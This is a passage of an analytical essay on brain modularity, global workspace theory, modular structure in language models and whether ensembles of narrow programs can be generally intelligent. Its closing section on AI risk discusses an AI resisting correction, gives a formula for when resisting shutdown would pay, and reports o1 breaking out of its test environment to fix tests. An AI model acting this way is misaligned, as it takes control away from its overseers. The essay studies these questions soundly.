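Brain damage can show whether the network is necessary for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and others reported in 2010 on 80 patients with damage to limited areas of the cortex. Damage within the multiple-demand regions predicted how much fluid intelligence a patient had lost, and damage elsewhere did not.

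This left open whether the patients had lost intelligence because of damage to nearby language regions. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do we need language to think?* (2018) describes how Woolgar's team tested this possibility, again with 80 patients. The researchers used scans of healthy people to make one map for each network, showing how likely each small piece of brain was to belong to it. They then compared each patient's damage with both maps. In simplified form, the damage to a network is

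D = Σ Lᵥ · pᵥ

where v is one small piece of brain, Lᵥ is its volume if the injury destroyed it and zero otherwise, and pᵥ is the probability that it belongs to the network. Suppose two patients have each lost 20 cubic centimetres. If the average probability for the multiple-demand network is 0.6 in the area that one patient lost and 0.1 in the area that the other lost, their scores are 12 and 2, although their injuries are equally large.

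Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted the loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the language network did not. The reverse was true for a language task. This double dissociation between whole networks is among the best evidence that the brain has a shared system for hard problems alongside specialised ones.

*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* gives reason to doubt that all parts of the multiple-demand network contribute equally to fluid intelligence. It compared 227 patients, each with damage on one side of the brain, with 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and those with damage on the right did worst. If the parietal part of the network were equally important, some patients with damage outside the frontal lobes should also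 have had trouble. However, a comparison of such broad groups could have missed an effect of parietal damage, because only some of the non-frontal patients had it.

The network's function is less certain than its location. One clue comes from an experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, in which people had to detect targets according to several rules but needed only one rule at a time. Adding rules impaired the performance of people with lower fluid intelligence, even though no single step became harder. This fits Duncan's view that the network divides a complex problem into simpler parts and focuses attention on the current one.

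The multiple-demand network is general in the sense that many tasks use it, but it could not do those tasks alone. For example, a person with a damaged face area cannot recognise a friend's face, even if their multiple-demand regions are intact.

### New jobs for old regions

Fodor expected modules to have fixed circuits, but people who are blind from an early age use the visual cortex for tasks other than seeing. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that it becomes active when blind people read Braille. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues briefly disrupted the area with magnetic pulses to test whether blind readers rely on this activity. The pulses made them misidentify letters by touch but had no such effect on sighted people. In 2000, Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman blind from birth who had been an expert Braille reader until strokes damaged both sides of her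 visual cortex. She could still feel the dots but could no longer read them.

In people born blind, parts of the visual cortex can take part in language. Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2011 that these parts respond more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words.

These findings show that a region's job depends partly on the input it receives, but not that any region can do any job. In 2023 Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed well-known cases of this kind and argued that the brain was strengthening abilities a region already had, not giving it new ones. Some specialisation also survives without sight. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and others asked people blind from birth to feel 3D-printed faces, and found a face-selective region in roughly the same place as in sighted people.

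Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, thinks that every brain normally reuses the same regions for different kinds of task. In 2010 he analysed 1,469 imaging experiments from eleven areas of mental life, such as vision, memory, emotion and mathematics. A typical region of the cortex was active in experiments from nine of the eleven areas, but this number depends on the size of the regions. For example, Broca's area appears to handle both language and general problem-solving if it is treated as one region, but different patches within it handle each.

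Reuse is also compatible with some kinds of module. A computer chip can run a chess program and then a translation program, with no part of the chip reserved for either. Anderson accepts that a brain region could similarly take part in several specialised processes. His evidence is therefore stronger against modules with separate locations than against modules with separate functions.

### Signals across the whole brain

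Functional MRI measures blood oxygen rather than the activity of single neurons, so it gives a blurred picture. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that all use the same experiment, recorded neurons directly in mice. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), the group inserted 699 probes into the brains of 139 mice, covering 279 areas. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a small wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drink, and a mistake produced a burst of noise and a short wait.

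| What the neurons tracked | How widely the signal appeared |
|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | 0.5% of neurons, mostly in visual areas at first |
| The mouse's coming choice | 4% of neurons, in many parts of the brain |
| Speed of the wheel | Decodable from 163 of 201 areas |
| Reward or mistake | Decodable from nearly every area |

The percentages for the pattern and the choice come from comparisons that held the other factors constant. Signals about the pattern reached the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds and the main visual cortex after about 42. They appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 to 120 milliseconds. Visual processing therefore began in specialised areas, and its results then spread to other parts of the brain.

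Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few systems produce a given behaviour, but this goes somewhat beyond what the recordings show. A signal can reach an area that makes no use of it, and in earlier experiments researchers sometimes silenced areas with decision signals and saw little change in behaviour. The widespread reward signal may also have come mainly from licking. The recordings do show that, at least in a mouse, information travels much more freely than it would if brain areas were isolated from one another.

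### Shared patterns in monkeys

In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) looked for components that an animal uses in more than one task. They trained two monkeys on three tasks with overlapping parts. On each trial, a monkey saw a coloured shape and answered by looking at one of four targets.

| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
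|---|---|---|
| Shape | More like a bunny or a letter T | Upper left or lower right |
| First colour task | More green or more red | Upper left or lower right |
| Second colour task | More green or more red | Lower left or upper right |

The first colour task combines the judgement from the second colour task with the eye movements from the shape task. If the brain builds tasks from reusable parts, neurons should represent colour the same way in both colour tasks, and eye movements the same way in the first colour task and the shape task.

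These parts need not be separate groups of neurons. Suppose two neurons, A and B, fire at these rates:

| | A | B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, look left | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Red, look right | 11 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| Green, look left | 4 | 6 | −2 | 10 |
| Green, look right | 9 | 11 | −2 | 20 |

The difference between the two neurons' activity always gives the colour, and the sum always gives the movement, even though neither neuron is dedicated to colour or movement. Each combination is a simple example of a subspace, a pattern across many neurons that carries one kind of information.

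To find the real patterns, Tafazoli and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that in its simplest form multiplies each neuron's activity xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A score above zero means red, and a score below zero means green. The researchers set the classifier's weights using one colour task, then applied them to the other. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, the classifier still identified the colour. The two tasks required different eye movements, so it could not have been detecting those instead. Colour patterns carried over less well in three of the other four regions, and not at all in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Movement patterns carried over in all five regions.

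The timing also fitted the idea of reusable steps. In the first colour task, the shared colour pattern appeared 63 milliseconds before the shared movement pattern, and its strength on each trial predicted the later movement signal. But the study involved only two animals, and they had practised these tasks at length, so it is not evidence that they could perform an entirely new task by combining steps they had already learned.

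People can follow new combinations of familiar rules in simple cases. *Cognitive Control*, a review, describes experiments in which people did this correctly on the first attempt. Classifiers trained on prefrontal activity during familiar combinations also worked on the new ones. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports patterns of neural activity in mice that recur across different stages of one task. The components in all these studies are operations such as "judge the colour" or "look left", which are much smaller than a module for language or faces.

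### Intelligence and the brain's wiring

Some neuroscientists doubt that any one network is the basis of general intelligence. Ramsey Wilcox and colleagues tested this idea in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026). The connectome is the complete map of connections between brain regions. The researchers combined scans of the brain's wiring with scans of its activity at rest, and tried to predict the general intelligence of 831 healthy young adults, as measured by test scores. Petrova (2026) reports in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* that models using connections from the whole brain made better predictions than models limited to one network. Weak connections over long distances were especially informative.

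Wilcox and colleagues also found that intelligence was related to regions with high "modal control", an estimate of how well a region can push the brain into states that are hard to reach. They interpret these regions as coordinators. However, using data from the same project, Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026) found in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* that such control measures predicted intelligence about as well as a much simpler measure, the total strength of a region's connections. The two were so closely correlated (above 0.9 in the activity data) that the control measures provide little evidence of a special coordinating role.

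A much larger study supports the more basic claim that the relevant connections are widespread. In *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) examined 38,824 people aged 26 to 84. In 72 of the 85 brain regions they studied, people with more connections nearby tended to have higher general ability. The effects were modest. The typical standardised effect for the number of connections across the whole brain was 0.18, or roughly 3% of the differences between people. Much of this reflects brain size, because larger brains have more connections. When they corrected for the size of each region, the average regional effect fell from 0.10 to 0.03.

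These results do not contradict Woolgar's, because differences between healthy people can depend slightly on wiring throughout the brain even if damage to a few regions does the most harm to reasoning. Similarly, the average journey time in a city depends a little on every road, but closing a central bridge causes far more delay than closing a side street.

The evidence fits neither Fodor's theory nor massive modularity exactly. Fodor was right that faces and language have specialised machinery and that reasoning draws on information from many sources, but his modules are too sealed and too fixed. The stronger versions of massive modularity lack evidence of separate modules for reasoning about particular subjects, and the weakest versions are compatible with almost any finding. The brain is better described as having specialised regions, a shared network that many hard tasks engage, and heavy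 reuse of the same regions and patterns of activity. The specialised regions develop together and constantly exchange information, and the patients who lost one of them had all grown up with the others.

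## Does the brain's modularity support calling ensembles general?

People sometimes defend ensembles by pointing to the brain's specialised regions. Set out in full, the argument is short:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. The human mind consists of specialised parts.
3. So consisting of specialised parts does not rule out general intelligence.

The argument is valid, because one example refutes a claim that something never happens. But its conclusion is modest. Write S(x) for "x consists of specialised parts" and G(x) for "x is generally intelligent". The premises establish

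∃x (S(x) ∧ G(x))

which means that at least one thing is both. To conclude that a given ensemble is general because of its specialised parts, we would need

∀x (S(x) → G(x))

which means that everything with specialised parts is general. Facts about the brain cannot establish that. A bicycle consists of metal parts and can carry a rider, but a box containing the same parts cannot.

Goldfeder and colleagues would reject even the modest conclusion, since they deny that people are generally intelligent. A more serious problem is that "consists of specialised parts" has two meanings. If it means that every part is specialised, the premise is massive modularity, and there is little evidence that reasoning works that way. If it means only that many parts are specialised, the premise is true, but the brain also has a shared network for hard problems. In that case, we can't draw conclusions from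 the brain about systems whose parts are all narrow, which include all four example systems.

### Fodor's input problem

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that a mind made only of modules could not work, because something has to decide which input goes to which module. Suppose a person has one module for social exchanges and another for moving objects, and sees a neighbour carry off a ladder. Before the social module can check whether the neighbour is cheating, something has to classify the scene as a social exchange.

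Suppose one module handles social scenes and another handles physical scenes. If a single mechanism classifies scenes for both modules, it has to process both kinds, so it is less specialised than either module. If each module has its own classifier, another mechanism has to route scenes to the classifiers, and the same question arises about that mechanism. Fodor concluded that the chain must end in a mechanism less specialised than the modules it serves.

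The philosopher John Collins replies in *On the input problem for massive modularity* that Fodor's input problem does not make massive modularity incoherent. He accepts that Fodor raises a different, real problem, which is how a mind actually recognises that a scene is a social exchange, but he thinks every theory of the mind faces it. Dan Sperber, in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001), thought the arguments in Fodor's book favoured massive modularity on the whole, but conceded that nobody yet understood the mind's architecture well enough to do more than speculate intelligently.

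Another limit of Fodor's argument is that it counts against ensembles only where sorting inputs requires understanding their content. A mechanism can accept every kind of input without being intelligent. A mail server, for example, accepts messages on every subject and sorts them by address alone.

### Modules that choose their own inputs

In *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005), Clark Barrett suggests that mental modules could work like enzymes, with no sorter to send each one its input. Lactase, which digests milk sugar, acts only on molecules that fit its shape, so nothing has to sort the contents of the gut for it. Modules could likewise monitor a common pool of information, process whatever matches their templates and return the results to the pool, where other modules may pick them up.

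An ensemble could work the same way. If someone put the Portuguese paper into a pool, the translator, the sequence extractor and the structure predictor would each respond in turn to the input they recognise, and the ensemble would produce the structure without a planner.

This is a good answer to the claim that modules need a general sorter, but it works less well as the pool grows. Suppose each program wrongly responds to 1% of the items it should ignore, and returns a useless result each time. With 20 programs, each item produces 0.2 useless results on average, and the errors die out. With 1,000 programs, each item produces ten, each of those produces ten more, and useless results soon make up most of the pool. Barrett's enzymes can also attach tags that regulate what other enzymes do, which might limit these errors if the tags are correct.

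Templates also work best when an item's relevance is obvious from its surface form. Portuguese is easy to recognise, but "Lovely music again last night" could be a compliment or the start of a quarrel between neighbours, and a program for settling quarrels would need a lot of knowledge about people to distinguish the two. Without a general sorter, each module in Barrett's design may need some general understanding of its own.

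### A shared stage for specialists

Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, published in 1988, also has specialists share information, but it strictly limits how much they share at once. Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed it into a theory of the brain. It has four steps:

1. Many specialised processes work at the same time, outside awareness.
2. Their results compete for a workspace that can hold very little.
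3. The brain suddenly amplifies the winning result, an event known as ignition.
4. The workspace broadcasts that result to the specialised processes, which use it.

Global workspace theory is meant to explain consciousness. It holds that a person is conscious of whatever the workspace is broadcasting. The theory is relevant to ensembles because it describes how specialists might work on a common problem without a general intelligence in charge. However, *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* objects that the workspace holds too little, for too short a time, to support solving complex problems.

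The largest test of the theory is described by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols while the researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners or, in epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull. Dehaene's version of the workspace theory gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and it had mixed results there:

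| Prediction about the prefrontal cortex | Result |
|---|---|
| It carries information about what the person sees | It distinguished faces from objects, but not one face or object from another, and there was little sign of which way a face was turned |
| It responds when a picture appears and again when it disappears | Many sites responded to the appearance, but in the main analysis none of 655 electrodes showed both responses |
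| It synchronises with the areas that process faces and objects | Not on the measure chosen in advance, but yes on a measure added later |

The missing second response is the most damaging result. When a blank screen replaces the picture, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, points out that insensitive equipment cannot explain the missing response, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the picture appeared.

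The rival theory also failed one of its main predictions. The test concerned where and when a workspace operates in the brain, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters could place the workspace elsewhere and keep its basic design. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out further tests in monkeys and mice. For ensembles, the workspace's location matters less than whether the specialists that share it use what they receive.

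### Using a message or passing it on

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, tested this in a small language model with four modules that can communicate only through a workspace. In each round, every module e writes a message pₑ, and the workspace broadcasts the mixture

b = Σ πₑ · pₑ

where πₑ is the share that module e wins in a competition with the other modules and with an empty option. One module knows who has each object, and another knows where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" takes both.

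A correct answer does not reveal which module worked it out. To find out, He and Wu used pairs of inputs like these:

- In the first, the football is with Jeff, who is in the room. Bill is in the hospital.
- In the second, the football is with Bill, who is in the kitchen.

They ran the model on the first input but replaced the message about who has the football with the one from the second input. If the receiving module doesn't use messages, it should still answer "room". If it only passes on an answer the sender computed, it should answer "kitchen". If it takes Bill's name from the message and looks up his location in its own memory, it should answer "hospital".

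Across 2,048 such cases, the four main versions of the model gave the "hospital" kind of answer 97% of the time, so the receiving module was combining the message with its own knowledge. But a different workspace model made almost no use of its broadcasts. In another comparison, between two models that differed only in their training data, one combined information while the other only passed on answers, and ordinary accuracy tests could not distinguish them. Giving specialists a workspace therefore does not guarantee that they will combine what they receive with what they already know.

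In the orchestrated system, a component cannot use a result in shared memory to correct itself if it does not accept that kind of input. For example, the Portuguese word "rato" can mean a rat or a mouse. If the translator chooses "rat" and another program then matches the protein to a mouse, the translator cannot use that result to correct its choice, because it accepts only Portuguese text.

### Lost in a rectangular room

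The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed that human flexibility comes from combining specialised systems. Spelke (2000) suggests that reading, calculation and even science combine a few "core knowledge systems", each representing one class of things for a limited set of purposes. The best-known evidence comes from disoriented people.

In a plain rectangular room, diagonally opposite corners look the same. If one has a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, so does the other. Painting one short wall blue makes the two corners different. In 1986 Ken Cheng found that disoriented rats looking for food in a rectangular box searched the correct corner and the opposite one equally often, although brightness, patterns and smells distinguished them. The rats used such cues in other tasks, so Cheng proposed that they reorient with a "geometric module" that takes in only the shape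 of their surroundings.

Hermer and Spelke (1994), in *A geometric process for spatial reorientation in young children*, found the same in children aged 18 to 24 months. A child watched someone hide a toy in a corner, and a parent then covered the child's eyes and turned the child around slowly. Even when one wall was blue, the children searched the two matching corners equally often, whereas adults went straight to the correct one.

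Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, asked whether adults use language to combine shape with colour. Sixteen students each watched an experimenter hide keys in a room of about 1.9 by 1.2 metres with one blue wall, turned around at least ten times with their eyes closed, and then pointed to where they thought the keys were. With nothing else to do, they usually chose the correct corner. When they also had to repeat a recording of newspaper articles word for word, they used the shape of the room but not the blue wall, like the rats and small children in earlier experiments.

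The researchers then tested two other explanations. To check whether any demanding second task would have the same effect, they had another group clap along to a changing rhythm. This group still searched mostly in the correct corner, even though clapping was at least as distracting as repeating speech in a separate visual test. To check whether people who were repeating speech had failed to notice the wall, the researchers hid an object directly behind the blue wall or the white one. People who were repeating speech could remember which colour to choose. They apparently knew the shape and the colour but could not combine them into "left of the blue wall".

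The rhythm task also made people less accurate than having no second task, so the interference was not purely linguistic. Later studies weakened the result much further. It therefore offers only limited support for building ensembles by giving isolated specialists a common language.

The first problem was that children's performance depended on the size of the room. *Children's Use of Landmarks* (Learmonth, Nadel and Newcombe, 2002) tested young children in rooms of two sizes and found that they could use the coloured wall in the larger one. *Why size counts* (Learmonth, Newcombe and colleagues, 2008) found this ability in children as young as 18 months, years before they reliably say "left" and "right". Lee and Spelke (2010) accept that children rely on shape alone only under certain conditions, such as in a room of 1.2 by 1.8 metres. One explanation is that a distant wall is a better guide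 to direction than a near one, because its direction changes less as a person moves.

The room's shape mattered too. When Nardini and others (2008) removed the bias towards geometry, children aged 18 to 24 months used the wall colours. They did only slightly better than chance, so language might still improve the skill without being necessary for it.

The effect of repeating speech was also inconsistent. Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues found in *Spatial reorientation* that repeating speech did not stop adults from using the features of a large square room. In *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, it interfered with reorientation only when the instructions were unclear and there were visual distractions. Repeating meaningless syllables had a similar effect, which is hard to explain if the interference came from a competing use of language.

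Shape still seems to have a special role in how people get their bearings. But the specialised process is less isolated than the early experiments suggested, and people can combine shape and colour without putting the combination into words. This agrees with evidence that people with severe aphasia can still reason. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that a common language is enough to turn separate specialised processes into a flexible mind.

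### Grown together or bolted together

Brain regions differ from the twenty programs in at least three ways that affect how well they work together.

The brain's modules develop alongside the other modules that will use their results. A child, for example, learns to recognise faces while also learning people's names and what to expect from them. In an ensemble, different teams may have trained the translator and the structure predictor without knowing that anyone would connect them.

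Brain regions also exchange signals continuously, while most programs exchange only finished results. For example, a listener's understanding of a sentence can change which word they hear in it. In the orchestrated system, the translation program finishes before any other program receives the text.

Finally, the brain reuses its regions for different jobs, and a child's brain can reorganise extensively. Children who have one hemisphere removed to treat epilepsy can develop close to normal mental abilities with the other. If someone deleted ten of the routed system's twenty programs, the other ten would never learn to do the work of the deleted ones.

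It is hard to know which of these differences matter for general intelligence, because the human brain has all three features and one example is not enough to determine which are essential. Language models are a useful second example.

### Specialised neurons in language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for brain-like specialisation in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each artificial neuron i, they estimated its importance as

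importanceᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · gᵢ

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the neuron's activity on the two versions, and gᵢ is how sensitive the model's preference for the right answer is to that activity. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the difference between the problems and the answer depends on its response.

They then compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. To check that the neurons really mattered, the researchers replaced their activity with the values from the other version of the problem:

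| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting the language neurons produced grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact, while disrupting the physical reasoning neurons produced wrong conclusions in good English. This pattern resembles the evidence from brain injuries.

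The separation is far from complete. The overlap between domains is 3.0% of neurons, many times the roughly 0.1% or less expected between two random sets of this size. Han and colleagues also assigned many of the tasks to brain networks by their general character, without brain-scan evidence for those particular tasks.

Other studies show that such results can depend on how researchers search for specialised neurons. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*, selected the units that responded most strongly to social or mathematical problems. Disabling the mathematical units often harmed social reasoning more than disabling the social ones did. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to English or Chinese in 17 models and found that the answer depended on the definition of importance.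 Han and colleagues got similar results with several ways of disabling neurons, which makes their main finding more reliable.

Nobody designed these models to have separate parts for language and reasoning. Han and colleagues suggest that separation prevents interference, because if the same neurons handled everything, learning more about physics could damage what the model had learned about people. In GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, they found only a division between language and everything else. Finer specialisation appeared only in models that could do the tasks.

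This makes a trained language model a closer parallel to the brain than any of the four example systems. Its specialised parts develop together, exchange signals at every layer and overlap. The model may also have something like a workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal representations that a model can report and use in flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see close similarities to the human workspace, though Dehaene helped develop global workspace theory and so is not a neutral judge. The football experiment is a reminder that a structure resembling a workspace must also function as one.

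But the parallel does little to support calling ensembles general. A language model is one network, and its language neurons could not write a sentence on their own. Specialisation in these models also seems to result from learning to do many things, which is no reason to expect that joining specialists together will produce general ability.

### Which example systems does the analogy help?

The analogy with the brain answers one objection to all four systems, that nothing with specialised parts could be general. It gives the collection no further support, because the person does all the combining. It gives the routed system no further support either, because the programs never use one another's results and the router faces Fodor's problem whenever a request is hard to classify.

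The orchestrated system is somewhat more like a brain, because its programs can build on one another's work through the shared memory, though each can use only the kind of input it was built for and none change with experience. The analogy best supports the extensible system, which can adapt an old program for a new job, somewhat as the brain reuses its regions, and could replace some of the programs it lost. But its new programs still train alone. If it retrained all its programs together each time it added one, and let them exchange signals while they worked, it would be much more like a brain, but it would also be turning into a single network.

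## How does the answer change the arguments about AI risk?

The best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is about a single agent, so it may need to change if general ability can belong to many programs. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, put the concern in a sentence that *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* quotes: people might build autonomous agents that are much more intelligent than humans and pursue goals that conflict with ours. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reduces the argument to two claims, that AI powerful enough to transform society will be an agent and that such agents will seek power. With its other assumptions written out, the argument has five premises:

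1. Someone builds AI with broad abilities, including strategy and persuasion, that exceed those of people.
2. The AI pursues long-range goals.
3. Some of these goals conflict with what people want.
4. The AI resists correction, because almost any long-range goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes.
5. AI speeds up AI research, which leaves people little time to learn how to control the results.

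Narrow components can together provide broad ability if they cover enough tasks. The many skills needed for AI research can also belong to separate programs. Long-range goals are harder to divide among components, because something has to store the goal from one month to the next and choose actions that serve it. The routed system cannot do this because it keeps nothing between requests. The planner and shared memory in the orchestrated system could, but only if someone gave them a goal that extends beyond a single task.

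The length of a goal also affects whether a system has a reason to resist correction. Suppose a system gains v units of whatever it values in each hour of operation and expects to run for T more hours. If resisting a shutdown would work with probability p and cost c, then by the system's own standards resistance pays when

p · v · T > c

For a translation program with two minutes of work left, T is 1/30 of an hour, so trying to avoid shutdown is almost never worthwhile. For an agent told to maximise a company's profit over ten years, T is about 87,600 hours, and even a small chance of avoiding shutdown may make the attempt worthwhile. The formula applies only to a system that understands that someone might shut it down, and none of the twenty narrow programs understands this.

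### General ability without a unitary agent

Drexler used his services model to argue that people could have all the benefits of superintelligence without building a unitary agent, a single system that pursues its own goals across many situations. Part of his case concerns what happens when rational agents work together. Researchers had often assumed that a group of them would behave like one large agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising expected utility,

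U(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

where a is an action, p(o | a) is the probability that it leads to outcome o, and u(o) is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. Drexler points out that this theorem doesn't require the agent to care about very much. A translation service can satisfy it while valuing nothing beyond the current sentence. He adds that a group of agents that each maximise a utility function need not maximise one as a group.

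Three services that vote on three plans illustrate this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
| Service B | Plan Y | Plan Z | Plan X |
| Service C | Plan Z | Plan X | Plan Y |

In a group of three, two members may prefer X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X. A utility function for the group's majority preferences would need u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X), which is impossible. A group of services also differs from a single agent in practice, because a client can ask one service to criticise another's plan.

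This is a good argument that a group of services need not be an agent, but it does not show that a group never will be. If a single planner chooses between X, Y and Z, there is no vote and no cycle. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a unitary agent, and that harmful agent-like behaviour could arise without anyone intending it.

Drexler's account of AI research weakens the link between rapid progress and agents. In the older picture, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, an intelligent machine designs a better one, and many people imagined this as a program rewriting itself. Drexler instead describes separate research services that share the work. Each round of research improves the tools for the next, but no program improves itself. He also argues that AI good enough to improve AI would exist before AI good enough to seize control of the world, so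 developers could use the earlier AI in ordinary research while they could still inspect and test its parts.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that recursive improvement can run through a network of AI agents, people and computers, but cautions that greater use of AI in research counts as recursive improvement only if each cycle increases the capacity for further improvement. If it does, the premise about faster AI research holds even without a unitary agent. Drexler's model makes a secret leap inside one machine less likely, but progress could still be too fast for people to control.

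Drexler also expected little demand for unitary agents, because customers want products such as a spacecraft design or a proof, which a set of services could supply. He thought separate services would also be easier to control, because a component cannot pass on information it never had and developers could monitor which services a task uses. For example, a system that organises food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery. If it also called on one for making nerve poisons, the monitor could raise an alarm.

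He did not consider this future safe. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thought someone would probably build the agents unless others actively prevented it. Services could make the agents easier to build. They could also empower people who want to cause harm. They could disrupt employment, privacy and military security, and supply enjoyable products that harm their users, as addictive games do now.

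### Pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push developers away from AI that only gives advice. The economic part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only some of its steps get faster. If a person's work takes up a share h of the original time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, then

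overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a person checks every decision a machine makes, and the checking takes half the total time. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times faster. No improvement to the machine can make the process more than twice as fast, but a competitor can avoid this limit by removing the person.

People also become less useful for checking a machine's work as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

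Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses which data to collect and how long to think about a problem can learn more efficiently. An agent can also imitate a tool by taking no action except to answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided that it learns when not to act. This is a strong reason to expect AI that makes choices, but a weaker reason to expect AI with long-range goals, because a program can choose which part of a picture to examine without having a long-range goal. The economic argument is more worrying on this point, since a company that removes its human reviewers may also let the system choose its own intermediate goals.

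In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. To write the essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He also noted that people use most of the same faculties for most tasks, so many separate services would duplicate one another, and merging them would be more efficient.

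Ngo worried most about the part of Drexler's proposal that combines the services. An overseer that can assemble services for any task would need to understand the world broadly and run for a long time to carry out complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of limited services too. If so, their real disagreement is over whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one. HuggingGPT relies on a capable language model as its planner, which favours Ngo's view.

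Ngo also described how a company might drift into building a dangerous system. Once a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The combined system might then receive an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

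They both also expected services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, and both thought a superintelligence made of services was significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one. Ngo still wanted researchers to concentrate on unified agents, because a small proportional reduction in a large risk can be worth more than a large reduction in a small one. In his example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes 4.5.

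### Drexler's forecast in 2026

Drexler was wrong about demand. The leading products of 2026 are broad models that act as agents, and people buy them because they want a task done, not only advice on how to do it. Branwen predicted that AI companies would build agents because it makes business sense. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that companies are deliberately doing so for that reason.

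Drexler was closer to the truth about many systems working together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes teams of agents as the standard way to divide up work and run long projects, and notes that many agents working together produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. But these agents are not the specialists Drexler imagined.

His distinction between limited and open-ended goals also remains useful. An agent that repairs a piece of software and then stops would count as a service in his model. Companies have clearly built agents, but there is much less evidence of demand for AI with goals of its own. However, an agent with a limited task may still overstep its limits to complete it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

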